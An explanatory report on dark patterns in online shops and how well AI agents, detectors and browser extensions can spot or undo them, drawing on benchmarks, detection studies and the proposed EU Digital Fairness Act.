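# How far AI agents can protect users from dark patterns and manipulative commercial design

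## What dark patterns are and what a protective agent could do about them

Dark patterns, also called deceptive patterns, are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into choices they did not intend. People lose money, personal data and time to them. The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. Since then, researchers have catalogued these designs and regulators have begun to ban them. A newer idea is to protect users with personal agents. A personal agent is software that perceives, decides and acts on online services for one person. It is usually built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

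Suppose a user wants flowers for under $30, picks a bouquet and goes to the checkout. The order also includes a vase and premium shipping, because the florist's site ticked those boxes in advance. A user in a hurry pays for all three. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains several hundred test tasks built around situations like this one, and sorts the dark patterns in them into six kinds. The vase is an example of sneaking. A florist could also use the other five, and the table gives an invented example of each. The last column shows the steering rate for the study's human participants, which is the share of attempts in which a dark pattern gets the outcome its designer wanted.

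| Kind | How it works | On the florist's site | People steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sneaking | Adds costs, products or commitments without clear consent | Vase and premium shipping already ticked | 54.5% |
| Obstruction | Makes an action the seller dislikes needlessly slow or hard | A weekly flower subscription that takes one click to start and nine screens to end | 44.0% |
| Forced action | Demands an unwanted step before the wanted one | A sign-up form that seems compulsory, with guest checkout behind a small link | 33.8% |
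| Misdirection | Uses colour, size or wording to favour one option and obscure another | A bright "Protect my flowers" button over a pale "No, let them wilt" | 23.3% |
| Urgency | Creates time pressure or scarcity | A countdown that restarts on every visit | 22.7% |
| Social proof | Shows activity or praise that may be invented | "14 people are viewing this bouquet" | 17.7% |

Attention capture does not fit into this table because the harm does not come from any single click. Autoplay, endless scrolling and feeds ranked by predicted engagement prolong use beyond what the user wanted. Someone can choose to watch each video and still spend more of the evening watching than they intended. A florist has little use for such designs, but the social network that carried the florist's advertisement earns its money from them.

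### How common the designs are, and how well they work

The best-known count of dark patterns comes from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), for which Arunesh Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping sites. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, roughly 11% of the total. These figures are lower bounds because the crawler looked only at text and would have missed designs that worked through colour or layout. They also found 22 companies that sold ready-made dark patterns to shops.

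Cuvin and colleagues give a higher figure, writing that studies found dark patterns on a majority of the sites and apps surveyed. They cite the 2019 crawl and a 2020 study of cookie banners by Midas Nouwens and colleagues. The crawl does not support that claim for shops, but the cookie study supports something close to it for consent banners. Of the 680 banners the researchers collected from popular British sites, only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they derived from European law. Prevalence therefore depends heavily on the setting, and an agent that handles cookie banners will encounter manipulation far more often than one that only compares prices.

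The standard reference on how dark patterns affect people is *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), in which the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz report two large experiments. In the first, they offered American adults a data-protection plan of doubtful value. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. A mild set of dark patterns, such as a pre-selected and "recommended" acceptance, raised that to 25.8%. An aggressive set, which added more screens and confusing questions for anyone who tried to decline, raised it to 41.9%. The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild one more than doubled sign-ups without a comparable backlash. That makes the mild version better for business and a more important target for a protective agent, because users are unlikely to ask for help against a design they have not noticed.

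In the later *SusBench* study, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted dark patterns into the live pages of 55 consumer websites and watched 29 people carry out tasks. Most participants did not realise that the researchers had added the designs. They avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided guilt-inducing language, fake reviews and visually inflated buttons in more than 85% of cases. These results are similar to those in the table above, where sneaking is at the top and social proof at the bottom. The two studies differ on forced action, which SusBench participants mostly avoided but which steered a third of attempts in DECEPTICON. We can conclude little from this difference, because one study had only 29 participants and the designs were implemented differently in each.

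DECEPTICON helps show whether dark patterns cause unwanted results, because each of its 600 generated tasks comes in versions with and without the pattern. Without it, people completed every task and never ended up with the unwanted result. With it, they were steered to that result 31% of the time, and the rate was 33% on 100 archived pages from real websites.

Both benchmarks omit some dark patterns. Guo and colleagues excluded nagging, because it has no definable structure on the page, and designs that take effect without any explicit action by the user. The measurements therefore cover single screens much better than pressure that builds up over weeks.

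Estimates of the total cost are rough. BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, estimates in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that unfair digital practices cause at least €7.9 billion in financial harm a year. In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimates that its new proposal could prevent €13.7 billion in harm a year, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Neither figure isolates dark patterns, and the second also includes the value of lost time and covers a wide package of rules.

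### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Cuvin and colleagues reserve the term dark pattern for designs that are deceptive or manipulative, intentional, and embedded in the interface. Ordinary advertising doesn't qualify because it isn't deceptive. Shops are allowed to persuade customers with flattering photographs and discounts, and few people would want an agent to block either. The definition also excludes clumsy design, which can frustrate people just as much but is unintentional, and phishing and malware, which come from outside the service.

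This definition is reasonable for an investigator who can read a company's internal emails, but an agent can see only the page. A pre-ticked box has the same code whether a manager tested its effect on revenue or a developer forgot to change a template. Researchers avoid this problem by deciding in advance what counts as a dark pattern, which nobody has done for a live website. In DECEPTICON, every dark pattern leads to something the user plainly would not want, such as the vase for someone who asked only for flowers. Human reviewers discarded almost 70% of the generated tasks because the pattern was faulty or redundant or the task could not be solved.

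An agent also can't always see the facts it needs to identify a dark pattern. When Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, presented the Commission's proposal, her example of a dark pattern was a false claim that only five items remain (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Whether such a claim is false depends on the seller's stock. A true claim may also pressure buyers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists the practices that the Commission put up for consultation, including countdown timers and scarcity claims that press the buyer even when the offer really is limited.

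Whether a feature is helpful also depends on the user. Daily streaks, which count consecutive days of use and drop to zero after a missed day, help some people keep a commitment and give others nagging guilt. Virkkunen defended leaving them available to adults, arguing that many people like them for exercise or for learning a language. Stroebele Romero names the language app Duolingo as the familiar example. Similarly, someone who forgot a birthday that falls tomorrow wants the premium shipping box ticked.

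A mandate, meaning the user's explicit instructions and limits for the agent, removes part of the difficulty. If the bouquet costs $24, the vase $8 and premium shipping $10, the order comes to $42, and an agent with a $30 cap can reject it without judging the florist's motives. But if the bouquet costs $18, the vase $6 and shipping is free, the $24 total is under the cap. The agent then has to work out whether a person who asked for flowers would also like a vase. Leaving it out is probably right, and asking is safer, but an agent that asks about every such item saves the user little effort.

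### How European law draws the line

Legislators have faced the same problem, and those in the EU have mostly settled it by judging a design by its likely effect instead of the designer's motive. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, bans online platforms from building interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to decide freely.

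The article covers less than it seems to. It binds only online platforms, which in this law means services that publish material from their users, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it doesn't apply to a florist with its own web shop. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article also exempts anything already covered by the General Data Protection Regulation or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. This exemption excludes much of what happens at a checkout, even on a marketplace.

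The older laws do give consumers some protection. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a buyer who paid for an extra because of a pre-ticked box can demand the money back. But the laws are hard to enforce. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that existing law often prohibited deceptive design, but that regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments while the practices spread.

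In response, the Commission has proposed the Digital Fairness Act. Its Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a manner "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to that of Article 25, but the scope is much wider because, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it covers every trader with an online interface.

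Article 10 also points to a list of ten designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances, with no need to argue about their effects case by case. Domínguez de Olazábal names fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), published two days before the proposal, adds free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which relays Euronews' reading of the draft, mentions false low-stock claims, nagging pop-ups and pre-ticked add-ons, so the list would cover the vase example.

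An agent can work with a list like this more easily than with a general test, though some entries are much easier than others. A pre-ticked add-on is visible on the page. An agent can detect repeated requests to reconsider if it keeps a record of earlier screens. But it can't tell a false low-stock claim from a true one without the seller's own data.

The Commission could later extend the list through delegated acts, which don't require a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome that power but object that it covers only digital practices and not the rest of the blacklist that the new regulation would inherit from the 2005 directive. They also point to a provision that matters for attention capture, because it makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision",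 so consumer law can apply even when nobody buys anything. They mention another that matters for sellers who look for loopholes, because it bans conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's digital chapter.

None of this is law yet. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, is a proposal dated 11 November 2026 for a regulation that would apply directly in all member states and replace the 2005 directive. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the regulation would apply only twelve months after entering into force. The Commission itself could then impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the most serious cross-border cases. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) harshly criticises much of the draft but calls the general ban on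 manipulative design ambitious, adding that everything will depend on whether authorities can enforce it. The draft also includes rules for AI agents that act on a consumer's behalf and an off switch for addictive features.

### What an agent can do, and what it sees

In the meantime, users can get some protection from an agent of their own. Broadly, an agent can warn the user, change the page, or act in the user's place.

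At the florist's checkout, the agent might put a note beside the order to warn the user that the site added two items they did not choose. A warning leaves the decision to the user, which respects differences between people, but it also requires the user's attention at every purchase, and these designs already exploit that attention.

The agent can change the page by editing it in the user's browser before or while the user reads it. It unticks both boxes, hides the countdown and gives "No thanks" the same size and colour as "Yes". This is technically feasible at least on relatively simple websites. Guo and colleagues cite work by Schäfer and colleagues in which generative models corrected some dark patterns on such sites in real time by rewriting their code. These edits affect only what runs in the browser, so they won't help if the florist accepts cancellations only by telephone.

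The most far-reaching option is for the agent to act in the user's place. The user gives instructions, such as to buy a bouquet under $30 with no extras, and the agent does the shopping. The agent then faces the countdown timer instead of the user, so the protection depends on whether the agent is harder to fool. Guo and colleagues write that capable agents might spot dark patterns better than people and make excellent delegates, while vulnerable ones would fail at the errands users hand over.

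Much depends on how the agent perceives the page. A web agent is a personal agent that operates websites through a browser. At each step, the language model receives the current state of the page and chooses an action, such as clicking or typing. The browser carries out the action, and the process repeats with the new state. Cuvin and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps. The model can receive the state of the page in several forms.

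- **Code.** The model receives the page's underlying text, a structured list of headings, links, fields and buttons. A pre-ticked box normally shows up as ticked, even if it sits far down the page in pale grey type. Colour, size and position are mostly lost, and with them the signs of misdirection.
- **Labelled screenshot.** Software draws a numbered mark on every element that the agent can click, and the model answers with a number. Researchers call this set-of-marks. The model sees the layout roughly as a person would, but only the part on screen, and it depends on the labelling software to have found the small "No thanks" link.
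- **Screen coordinates.** The model receives the plain image and answers with the point at which to click. This comes closest to human use, and it leaves the agent exposed to the same visual tricks, such as an oversized button or a faint opt-out.

Cuvin and colleagues tested agents of the last two types and left out those that read only text, because agents with vision usually navigate websites better. That choice is sensible for ordinary errands but less obviously so for protection, since the florist's ticked boxes are easier to find in the code and the inflated button is easier to find in the picture. An agent that reads both can compare them, but it needs more computation on every page.

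## Detecting manipulation on a page, in the small print and over time

An agent has to notice a dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box that adds a vase to a flower order, before it can do anything about it. Most detectors that researchers have built take a screenshot and return the dark patterns they find in it. Their performance is measured by precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of the dark patterns present that it finds. Suppose a shop's pages contain 16 dark patterns and a detector raises ten alarms, eight of them correct. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 50%. Some papers combine the two in an F1 score, a kind of average that drops sharply if either number is low, which would be 62% in this example.

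### Reading a single screen

The oldest approach is to list phrases that dark patterns tend to use and search for them. *AidUI* (Mansur, Salma and colleagues, 2023) added visual checks. Its program reads the text off a screenshot while a trained image model looks for telltale icons such as rating stars and toggle switches. It compares each piece of text with templates such as "only [number] in stock" and checks whether the text is much brighter, darker, larger or smaller than its neighbours. Each cue that fits counts as a vote, and the program reports at most two kinds of dark pattern per screen.

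On the florist's page, "Only 3 in stock" would match a template, but "Nearly gone!" would match only if somebody had written one for it. In tests, AidUI likewise did better on limited-time messages, which use predictable wording, reaching 95% precision and 73% recall. When it flagged advertisements as imitating ordinary content, it was wrong two times out of three. It also missed 41% of preselected choices, partly because their wording did not fit the templates.

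Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Tricks*, built UIGuard to detect dark patterns in mobile apps. It uses trained models to identify the elements on an Android screen, with their types and positions, then checks the combination against a hand-made table of rules. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, object that such rules need updating whenever designs change and that small changes in wording defeat them. In their example, an app offers seven free days but leaves out the price afterwards, so a rule has no text to match.

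Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can detect dark patterns without a template for every phrase. Shi and colleagues' system, DPGuard, first uses a small image classifier to sort screens into suspicious and clean. To save money, it sends only the suspicious ones to a multimodal model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which picks the dark patterns from a list of 21 kinds. Over 25 rounds, the team had the model write variants of its instructions, scored each on 100 examples and kept the best. This raised the F1 score for naming the pattern only from 50% to 53%.

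*DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) has an easier task. The system receives a screenshot and the name of one dark pattern, such as a harmful default setting, and retrieves a definition from the research literature. GPT-4o then lists the relevant features of the screen, compares them with the definition and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the pattern is present, with reasons.

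*Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns* (Nayak, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoBot, a system that uses vision software to turn a screenshot into a table with one row per element. Each row lists the element's text, position, font size and colours, and whether it is, for example, a ticked checkbox. Google's Gemini labels every row, and a second model re-examines the suspicious ones to remove false alarms. The language models receive the table instead of the screenshot because, in tests with screenshots, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the buttons on cookie banners and reported differences in prominence that did not exist. Another version uses a much smaller language model that can run on a laptop, so the user's screenshots stay private.

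The table gives each team's own overall figures. Those for UIGuard come from the abstract of *Unveiling the Tricks*.

| System | What it returns | Data | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AidUI | Up to two of 10 kinds of dark pattern | 501 app and web screenshots | 66% | 67% |
| UIGuard | Dark patterns on an app screen | 6,352 app screens | 82% | 77% |
| DPGuard | Any of 21 kinds, or "none" | 6,725 app and web screenshots | 63% | 69% |
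| DeceptiLens | Yes or no for one named kind, with reasons | Screenshots judged by 14 experts | 89% | 84% |
| AutoBot with Gemini | A label for every element | 1,152 websites | 90% | 97% |
| AutoBot on a laptop | A label for every element | 1,152 websites | 72% | 95% |

The scores in this table can't be used to rank the tools, because DPGuard sorts dark patterns into many kinds, while DeceptiLens makes a single yes-or-no classification. DPGuard's score also counts correctly identified screens without dark patterns, which make up a large part of its data. Its F1 score was 73% on mobile apps but only 50% on websites, and 28% for preselected options on websites.

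The systems also tend to do worse when other researchers test them. Shi and colleagues ran UIGuard on their own collection, asking only whether a screen was deceptive, and measured 33% precision, compared with the 82% its designers had reported on their task. When Nayak and colleagues tested DPGuard, it found none of the trick wording and 14% of the preselected options. These comparisons are partly unfair to the older system, because each team sorts dark patterns differently and has little reason to tune a competitor's software. But an agent will also encounter unfamiliar websites, such as a florist's, so I expect its accuracy to be closer to these retests than to the designers' own figures.

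Typical errors differ by system. AutoBot mistook promotional text inside product screenshots for disguised advertising, and its smaller models flagged a harmless Wikipedia passage because it mentioned money. Even with Gemini, a third of the preselected options it flagged were false alarms. This is surprising because a ticked box is easy to see, although the test included only 18 real cases. Presumably the hard part is deciding whether the default harms anyone, since a ticked box for "Remember my basket" looks much like one for "Add a vase".

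People disagree about such cases too. Kocyigit and colleagues had three researchers who had published on dark patterns judge each screen, and all three agreed on only 72% of them. Where they agreed, DeceptiLens missed nothing and had 86% precision. Where they split two to one, precision fell to 61%. The published overall precision of 89% is higher than both, which can't be right if it covers the same screens. Accuracy has the same problem, since pooling the two groups gives about 80% but the published figure is 90.5%. The figures for the separate groups are therefore a safer guide than the overall ones. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, Kocyigit argues that small and inconsistently labelled datasets prevent reliable evaluation of these tools.

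### Following a process across several pages

Sneaking and obstruction are hard to detect from a single screenshot. Nayak and colleagues left out items that shops slip into the basket, because spotting them requires a record of what the user did on earlier pages. They also left out nagging and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. *From Exploration to Revelation* (2024) describes a related gap for mobile apps, where automated detectors still needed a person to navigate to the right screen.

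A web agent can navigate websites itself. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested this on the sites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. Californian law entitles residents to see what these companies hold about them and requires the companies to provide a way to ask. An agent running on GPT-5 used page code and screenshots to look for each site's privacy policy, follow the instructions for making a request and open any form, but stopped before submitting it. For each site, it listed the ways to make a request and the fields in the form, and answered yes or no for each of eight dark patterns. It supported every "yes" with the relevant pages and wording.

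The researchers had labelled 100 of the sites by hand for comparison. How they instructed the agent mattered a great deal:

| Instructions to the agent | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and definitions only | 61% | 60% |
| Also told to act as a regulatory auditor | 50% | 73% |
| Also given worked examples | 80% | 74% |
| Also told to reason step by step | 88% | 74% |

The auditor role alone made the agent more likely to flag manipulation but not more accurate overall. The worked examples produced the clearest improvement, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was within the statistical noise. The team derived some of those examples from the same 100 sites, so the best figures may somewhat overstate how well the agent would perform on new sites.

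The agent did best on patterns that appear in one place. For needless extra steps, it had 95% precision and 91% recall. For hidden information, such as a link that doesn't look like one or instructions inside a collapsed section, precision was 85% but recall was only 41%. It also struggled with "privacy mazes", which scatter the instructions over several pages. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model loses details from earlier pages as its working memory fills up, though they didn't test this directly. When the agent correctly identified a pattern, its explanation was also correct in 98.5% of cases. Its main weakness was missing patterns, so a page it doesn't flag may still contain them.

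These figures cover only the visits that the agent completed. The browser software reported success on 95% of the hand-labelled sites, but the researchers' stricter check found that the agent had completed 87% of those visits, and 81% across all 456 sites. Crashes and timeouts caused about a quarter of the failures, and security barriers such as CAPTCHAs caused another quarter. In most of the rest, the agent failed to open every part of a form, couldn't find the request page or couldn't read a document. The researchers counted a visit as failed if the agent couldn't find the request page, although hiding that page may well be a dark pattern. If the sites where visits failed had as many dark patterns on average as the others, the agent found about 65% of the dark patterns on the hand-labelled sites (87% of 74%).

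An audit cost about $0.52 per broker. That is cheap for a regulator and reasonable for a user about to sign a yearly contract, but too much to spend on every page someone opens. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents for triage and having people decide borderline cases.

A personal agent has an advantage over an auditor because it knows what it was supposed to buy. If it selected only a bouquet and the order also includes a vase and premium shipping, it can find the additions by comparing the order with what it selected. It doesn't need a theory of manipulation or a trained classifier to do this.

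### Finding harmful terms in the small print

Some traps are in the small print rather than the interface. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (Tsai, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop that offered a fitness product for free. Its terms and conditions enrolled buyers in an $86-a-month app subscription that the payment page did not mention. The site ran for at least a year without a warning from any major browser.

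To learn what such terms look like, the team collected 1.9 million of them from 8,979 English-language shopping sites. They used GPT-4o to pick out the terms with financial consequences, and then the ones among those that looked unfavourable to customers. Software grouped terms with similar meanings, and the researchers used GPT-4o to help name the groups. They judged unfairness by the US Federal Trade Commission's standard, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. They identified 22 types of term, including automatic subscriptions after a free trial, cancellation fees, and the loss of account balances after a period of inactivity.

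The TermLens detector is a browser extension. It sends the address of the current page to a server, which collects the shop's terms and passes them to a language model. On a payment page, the extension reports only the harmful terms that the page itself doesn't disclose. This is sensible, because a $7 shipping charge in the terms won't surprise shoppers if it also appears above the "Pay" button.

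The researchers tested several models on 245 terms they had labelled by hand, about half of them unfavourable. With a simple description of the task, GPT-4o caught 73% of the unfavourable terms but wrongly flagged 59% of the others, which made it nearly useless. With the list of 22 types in its instructions, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 34%. After further training on just 244 labelled examples, it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 2.3%.

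The team used the trained model and found unfavourable financial terms on 42% of the shopping sites they took from a list of the web's 100,000 most popular sites. The rate was similar, at 47%, on sites from collections of fraudulent shops, so finding such a term is little help in judging whether a shop is a scam. The category is also broad, and includes restocking fees and return shipping charges, which many people expect and some will accept for a low price. An agent would do better to pick out the few terms that matter for the particular purchase, such as the return policy for an expensive coat or the renewal price of a trial.

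### What a single visit cannot reveal

Newer language models should reduce many of the errors above, since the published systems mostly rely on models from 2024 and 2025. A more capable model can find a preselected box, a confusing double negative or a pale "No thanks" link, because everything needed to recognise them is on the page. But the page alone doesn't show whether a stock count is false, a review is invented, a "before" price is inflated or the shop has raised a price for a particular customer.

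Some published scores are easy to misread. AutoBot with Gemini reached 94% precision and 96% recall for "fake scarcity / fake urgency". The people who labelled the test data also worked from screenshots, so the scores measure how well AutoBot recognises messages that pressure the buyer, not whether it can tell if they are false. One of the experts who reviewed DeceptiLens likewise objected that "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful".

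Countdowns are the easiest of these claims to check, because the agent can revisit the page. If the florist's offer ends in 15 minutes, the agent can open the page again in a fresh browser session ten minutes later. A timer that shows 15 minutes again isn't tied to a common deadline. If the price stays the same after the timer runs out, the deadline was false. Stock claims take longer to check, and the evidence is weaker. "Only 3 left" on every visit for two weeks looks suspicious, but the florist may restock each morning.

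To check a "before" price, an agent needs a price history. Suppose a vase costs $24, "reduced from $40", and daily records show that it cost $24 on 57 of the last 60 days. The discount is misleading even if the shop did once charge $40, because $24 is the usual price. In the EU, this test is fairly concrete because a shop that announces a price reduction must generally show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. An agent can't go back and record last month's prices once the user decides to buy, so it needs existing records from a price-tracking service or a group of agents that share the prices they see.

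Detecting personalised prices requires comparing what different users see. If one person sees a vase for $24 and another sees it for $27 at the same moment, the shop may be charging the second person more because of their browsing history. It may also be testing prices at random or including a different delivery cost. To tell these apart, agents would have to repeat the comparison with several users and with browser profiles that have no history. If the price also differs by $3 between two of these empty profiles, the user's history probably isn't the cause. Comparing prices this way also reveals to someone else what the user is shopping for, which is awkward for a tool meant to protect privacy.

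Fake reviews are probably the hardest manipulation to detect. A single well-written review offers few clues, since a language model can produce convincing praise in any style. Patterns across many pages are better evidence, such as a burst of five-star reviews on one day or accounts that praise dozens of unrelated products in similar words. The marketplace can also check whether the reviewer bought the item, but a shopper's agent usually can't.

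None of the detectors described above gathers this kind of evidence. Until an agent does, it can honestly tell users only that it could not verify a scarcity claim.

### How many alarms would be false

Even for patterns that are visible on the page, a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 pages are manipulative, a detector that catches 70% of them raises 70 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 pages, it raises 90 false alarms, and its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 44%. If the false-alarm rate falls to 2%, there are 18 false alarms and precision rises to 80%.

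In general, if *b* is the share of pages that are manipulative (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With recall fixed at 70%, the base rate makes an enormous difference:

| Manipulative pages | Precision at 10% false alarms | Precision at 2% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 26% |
| 10% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% |

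The middle row's base rate is close to that in the 2019 crawl, which found dark patterns on about 11% of shopping sites. The rate for cookie banners is nearer the bottom row's or beyond it, so the same detector could be trustworthy on banners and a nuisance on product pages. The formula also shows that cutting false alarms raises precision much more than improving recall does. At a 10% base rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, raising recall from 70% to 100% lifts precision only to 53%.

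Differences in base rates also distort comparisons between published systems. Shi and colleagues report 38% precision for GPT-4o alone and 86% for their trained image classifier, but their figures are consistent only if about 16% of the screens in GPT-4o's test were deceptive, compared with about 48% in the classifier's. If 16% of the classifier's test screens had been deceptive, its precision would have been about 56%, a much smaller lead over GPT-4o. The classifier was still the better detector, since it caught a larger share of the deceptive screens and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones, against GPT-4o's 25%.

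AutoBot's test is more realistic in this respect, because only about 7% of the page elements were deceptive. The laptop version wrongly flagged roughly 3% of the harmless elements, but these outnumbered the deceptive ones by about 13 to one. As a result, 28% of its alarms were false, and it raised more than one false alarm for every two websites.

The small print is an even more extreme case. TermLens flagged 10,150 of 1.9 million terms, about 0.5%. The laboratory test's 2.3% false-alarm rate would have produced about 44,000 false alarms, so the real rate must have been much lower, probably because most terms are obviously harmless. But even a rate of 0.2% would mean about 3,800 false alarms, more than a third of the terms flagged. The researchers did not report precision for the full collection, so the estimate that 42% of shops have unfavourable terms is less certain than the test results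 suggest.

Nayak and colleagues argue that false alarms do little damage because users can safely ignore them, while a missed dark pattern gives a false sense of security. That is reasonable for a single alarm, but in the 1,000-page example the user would get 90 false warnings alongside 70 useful ones, and would probably start to ignore them all.

An agent should therefore match the prominence of a warning to the strength of the evidence and the size of the possible loss. At 44% precision, it shouldn't interrupt the user, but it could put a small mark beside the suspicious element or run a second check first. Suppose a slower model re-examines the 160 flagged pages, keeps 90% of the correct alarms and rejects 80% of the false ones. That leaves 63 correct and 18 false alarms, a precision of 78%, and the slower model reads only 160 pages instead of 1,000. This calculation assumes the two models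 don't make the same mistakes, which is optimistic if they come from the same company. The same calculation applies to a guardrail model that monitors a shopping agent, except that its false alarms delay the agent's work.

It makes sense for an agent to interrupt the user when it has direct evidence of a problem and the mistake would be costly or hard to undo. Examples are an order that contains an item the user didn't choose and a free trial whose terms lead to an $86 monthly charge. For a claim like "Only 3 left", a quiet note that the agent couldn't check it is enough.

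## Warning the user or changing the page

An agent that finds an unrequested vase in a flower order can leave the decision to the user and change only what the user sees. The table shows four ways to do this at the florist's checkout.

| Intervention | What the agent does | At the florist's checkout | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Adds a border or note beside the element | "The shop added this vase" next to the ticked box | The user still has to read the note and act on it |
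| Hide | Stops the browser from displaying the element | The countdown disappears | The hidden information may be true |
| Rewrite | Changes the wording, colour or size | "No, let them wilt" becomes "No thanks", on a button as large as the other | The agent may get the meaning wrong |
| Answer | Ticks, unticks or clicks according to the user's preference | The vase is no longer ticked | The agent has to know the preference |

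A browser extension can do all four because a web page reaches the user's device as text. The browser turns the text into a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), and redraws the screen whenever the tree changes. An extension can run a program inside the page that adds, removes or modifies parts of the tree. *From Awareness to Action* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a Chrome extension called Dark Pita that works this way. If the user asks for a fairer version of Amazon's "Buy Now" button, a prepared script gives it the same colour as the alternative beside it. The extension saves the user's choice and reapplies it on the next visit.

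The four interventions aren't interchangeable. If an agent hid the ticked box for the vase, the box would stay ticked and the florist would still charge for the vase, but the charge would be harder to notice on the page. Similarly, hiding a cookie banner doesn't send the site a refusal, so a site that starts tracking before it gets an answer will keep tracking.

Cookie-consent tools answer the banner for the user by recognising its layout, opening the settings, switching off everything optional and saving. This suits cookies unusually well because thousands of sites ask almost the same question and most people's answer doesn't change. A single preference for "necessary cookies only" covers all these sites, but no single setting can tell an agent whether a user wants a particular product.

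### What users prefer

In an online survey, Schäfer (2023) showed people six visual countermeasures to visually skewed choices, guilt-inducing wording and low-stock messages. Respondents disliked both unannounced changes to a page and clutter. An agent can't fully avoid both, because a note about every change adds clutter.

In *Fighting Malicious Designs* (2024), Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues had people try three countermeasures against 13 dark patterns in a laboratory. One highlighted and explained the manipulation, one hid it, and one let the user switch between the original and the cleaned-up version. People's preferences depended on the pattern. Schäfer and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 61 people in *Investigating User Preference on Visual Countermeasures* (2025), and participants more often chose to hide the manipulation or leave it alone. An agent should probably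 choose a default for each kind of pattern and let the user change it.

These studies measured what people like, which may differ from what protects them. Someone can be pleased that a countdown timer is gone and still buy the product. A two-week trial of Dark Pita with 15 people also measured what they liked, and did not assess whether the tool changed their behaviour.

### Letting a language model rewrite the page

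Scripts like Dark Pita's work only where someone has prepared them. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, tried a more general method that also skips the separate detection step. They gave GPT-4o a page's code with the instruction "Make that less manipulative", then fed the result back for further rounds. In a second version of the instruction, they added 12 rules to prevent errors they had seen with the first.

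The researchers built 26 test pages, 22 of them manipulative and four fair. They ran each version of the instruction five times on every page, with ten rounds per run, which produced 2,600 redesigns. Three rounds worked best, and later ones tended to introduce new problems. The table shows the results for the manipulative pages after three rounds.

| Result | Short instruction | With 12 extra rules |
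| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulation removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| No real change, or slightly worse | 15% | 6% |
| Page broken, facts invented or essential information changed | 16% | 3% |

The conditions were favourable because the test covered only seven dark patterns, all of which work through wording or appearance. It left out obstruction, forced action and sneaking because edits in the browser often can't remove them. A tool that edits one page at a time also can't fix the "privacy mazes" that Sun and colleagues studied.

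Some of the errors were worse than the original manipulation. The model reversed the meaning of a confusingly worded checkbox, so people who followed the text would get the opposite of what they wanted. It added a claim that users could cancel a subscription at any time. It also changed a product's size from XXL to XL. At a 3% error rate, someone who sees 30 rewritten pages a week would encounter about one serious error each week, on a page that may look normal.

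*DPGuard* (Vom Bruch, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the same research group, tested the method on more real websites. Its browser extension is a different program from the detector of the same name described earlier. When the user clicks on part of a page, the extension removes irrelevant code, sends the rest to a language model and inserts the reply. It keeps the original so that the user can undo the change. The test consisted of 240 runs on ten of the earlier test pages and ten real ones, using GPT-4o and a smaller model that ran on a desktop computer.

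Manipulation decreased in 52% of the runs on test pages but only 12.5% of those on real pages, where no run removed it completely. More than half of the real-page runs produced no edit, often because the code was too long for the model. When the model edited a real page, the element still worked only 68% of the time. The extension therefore broke an element in about 17 real-page runs and reduced manipulation in about 15.

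Newer models accept much longer inputs, so most of the empty results should disappear. The breakages may be harder to prevent. A "Pay" button often works because a separate script has attached an action to it. If an extension replaces the button, the new one may look right but do nothing. An agent that edits a checkout should therefore change the existing elements where it can and leave the payment controls alone.

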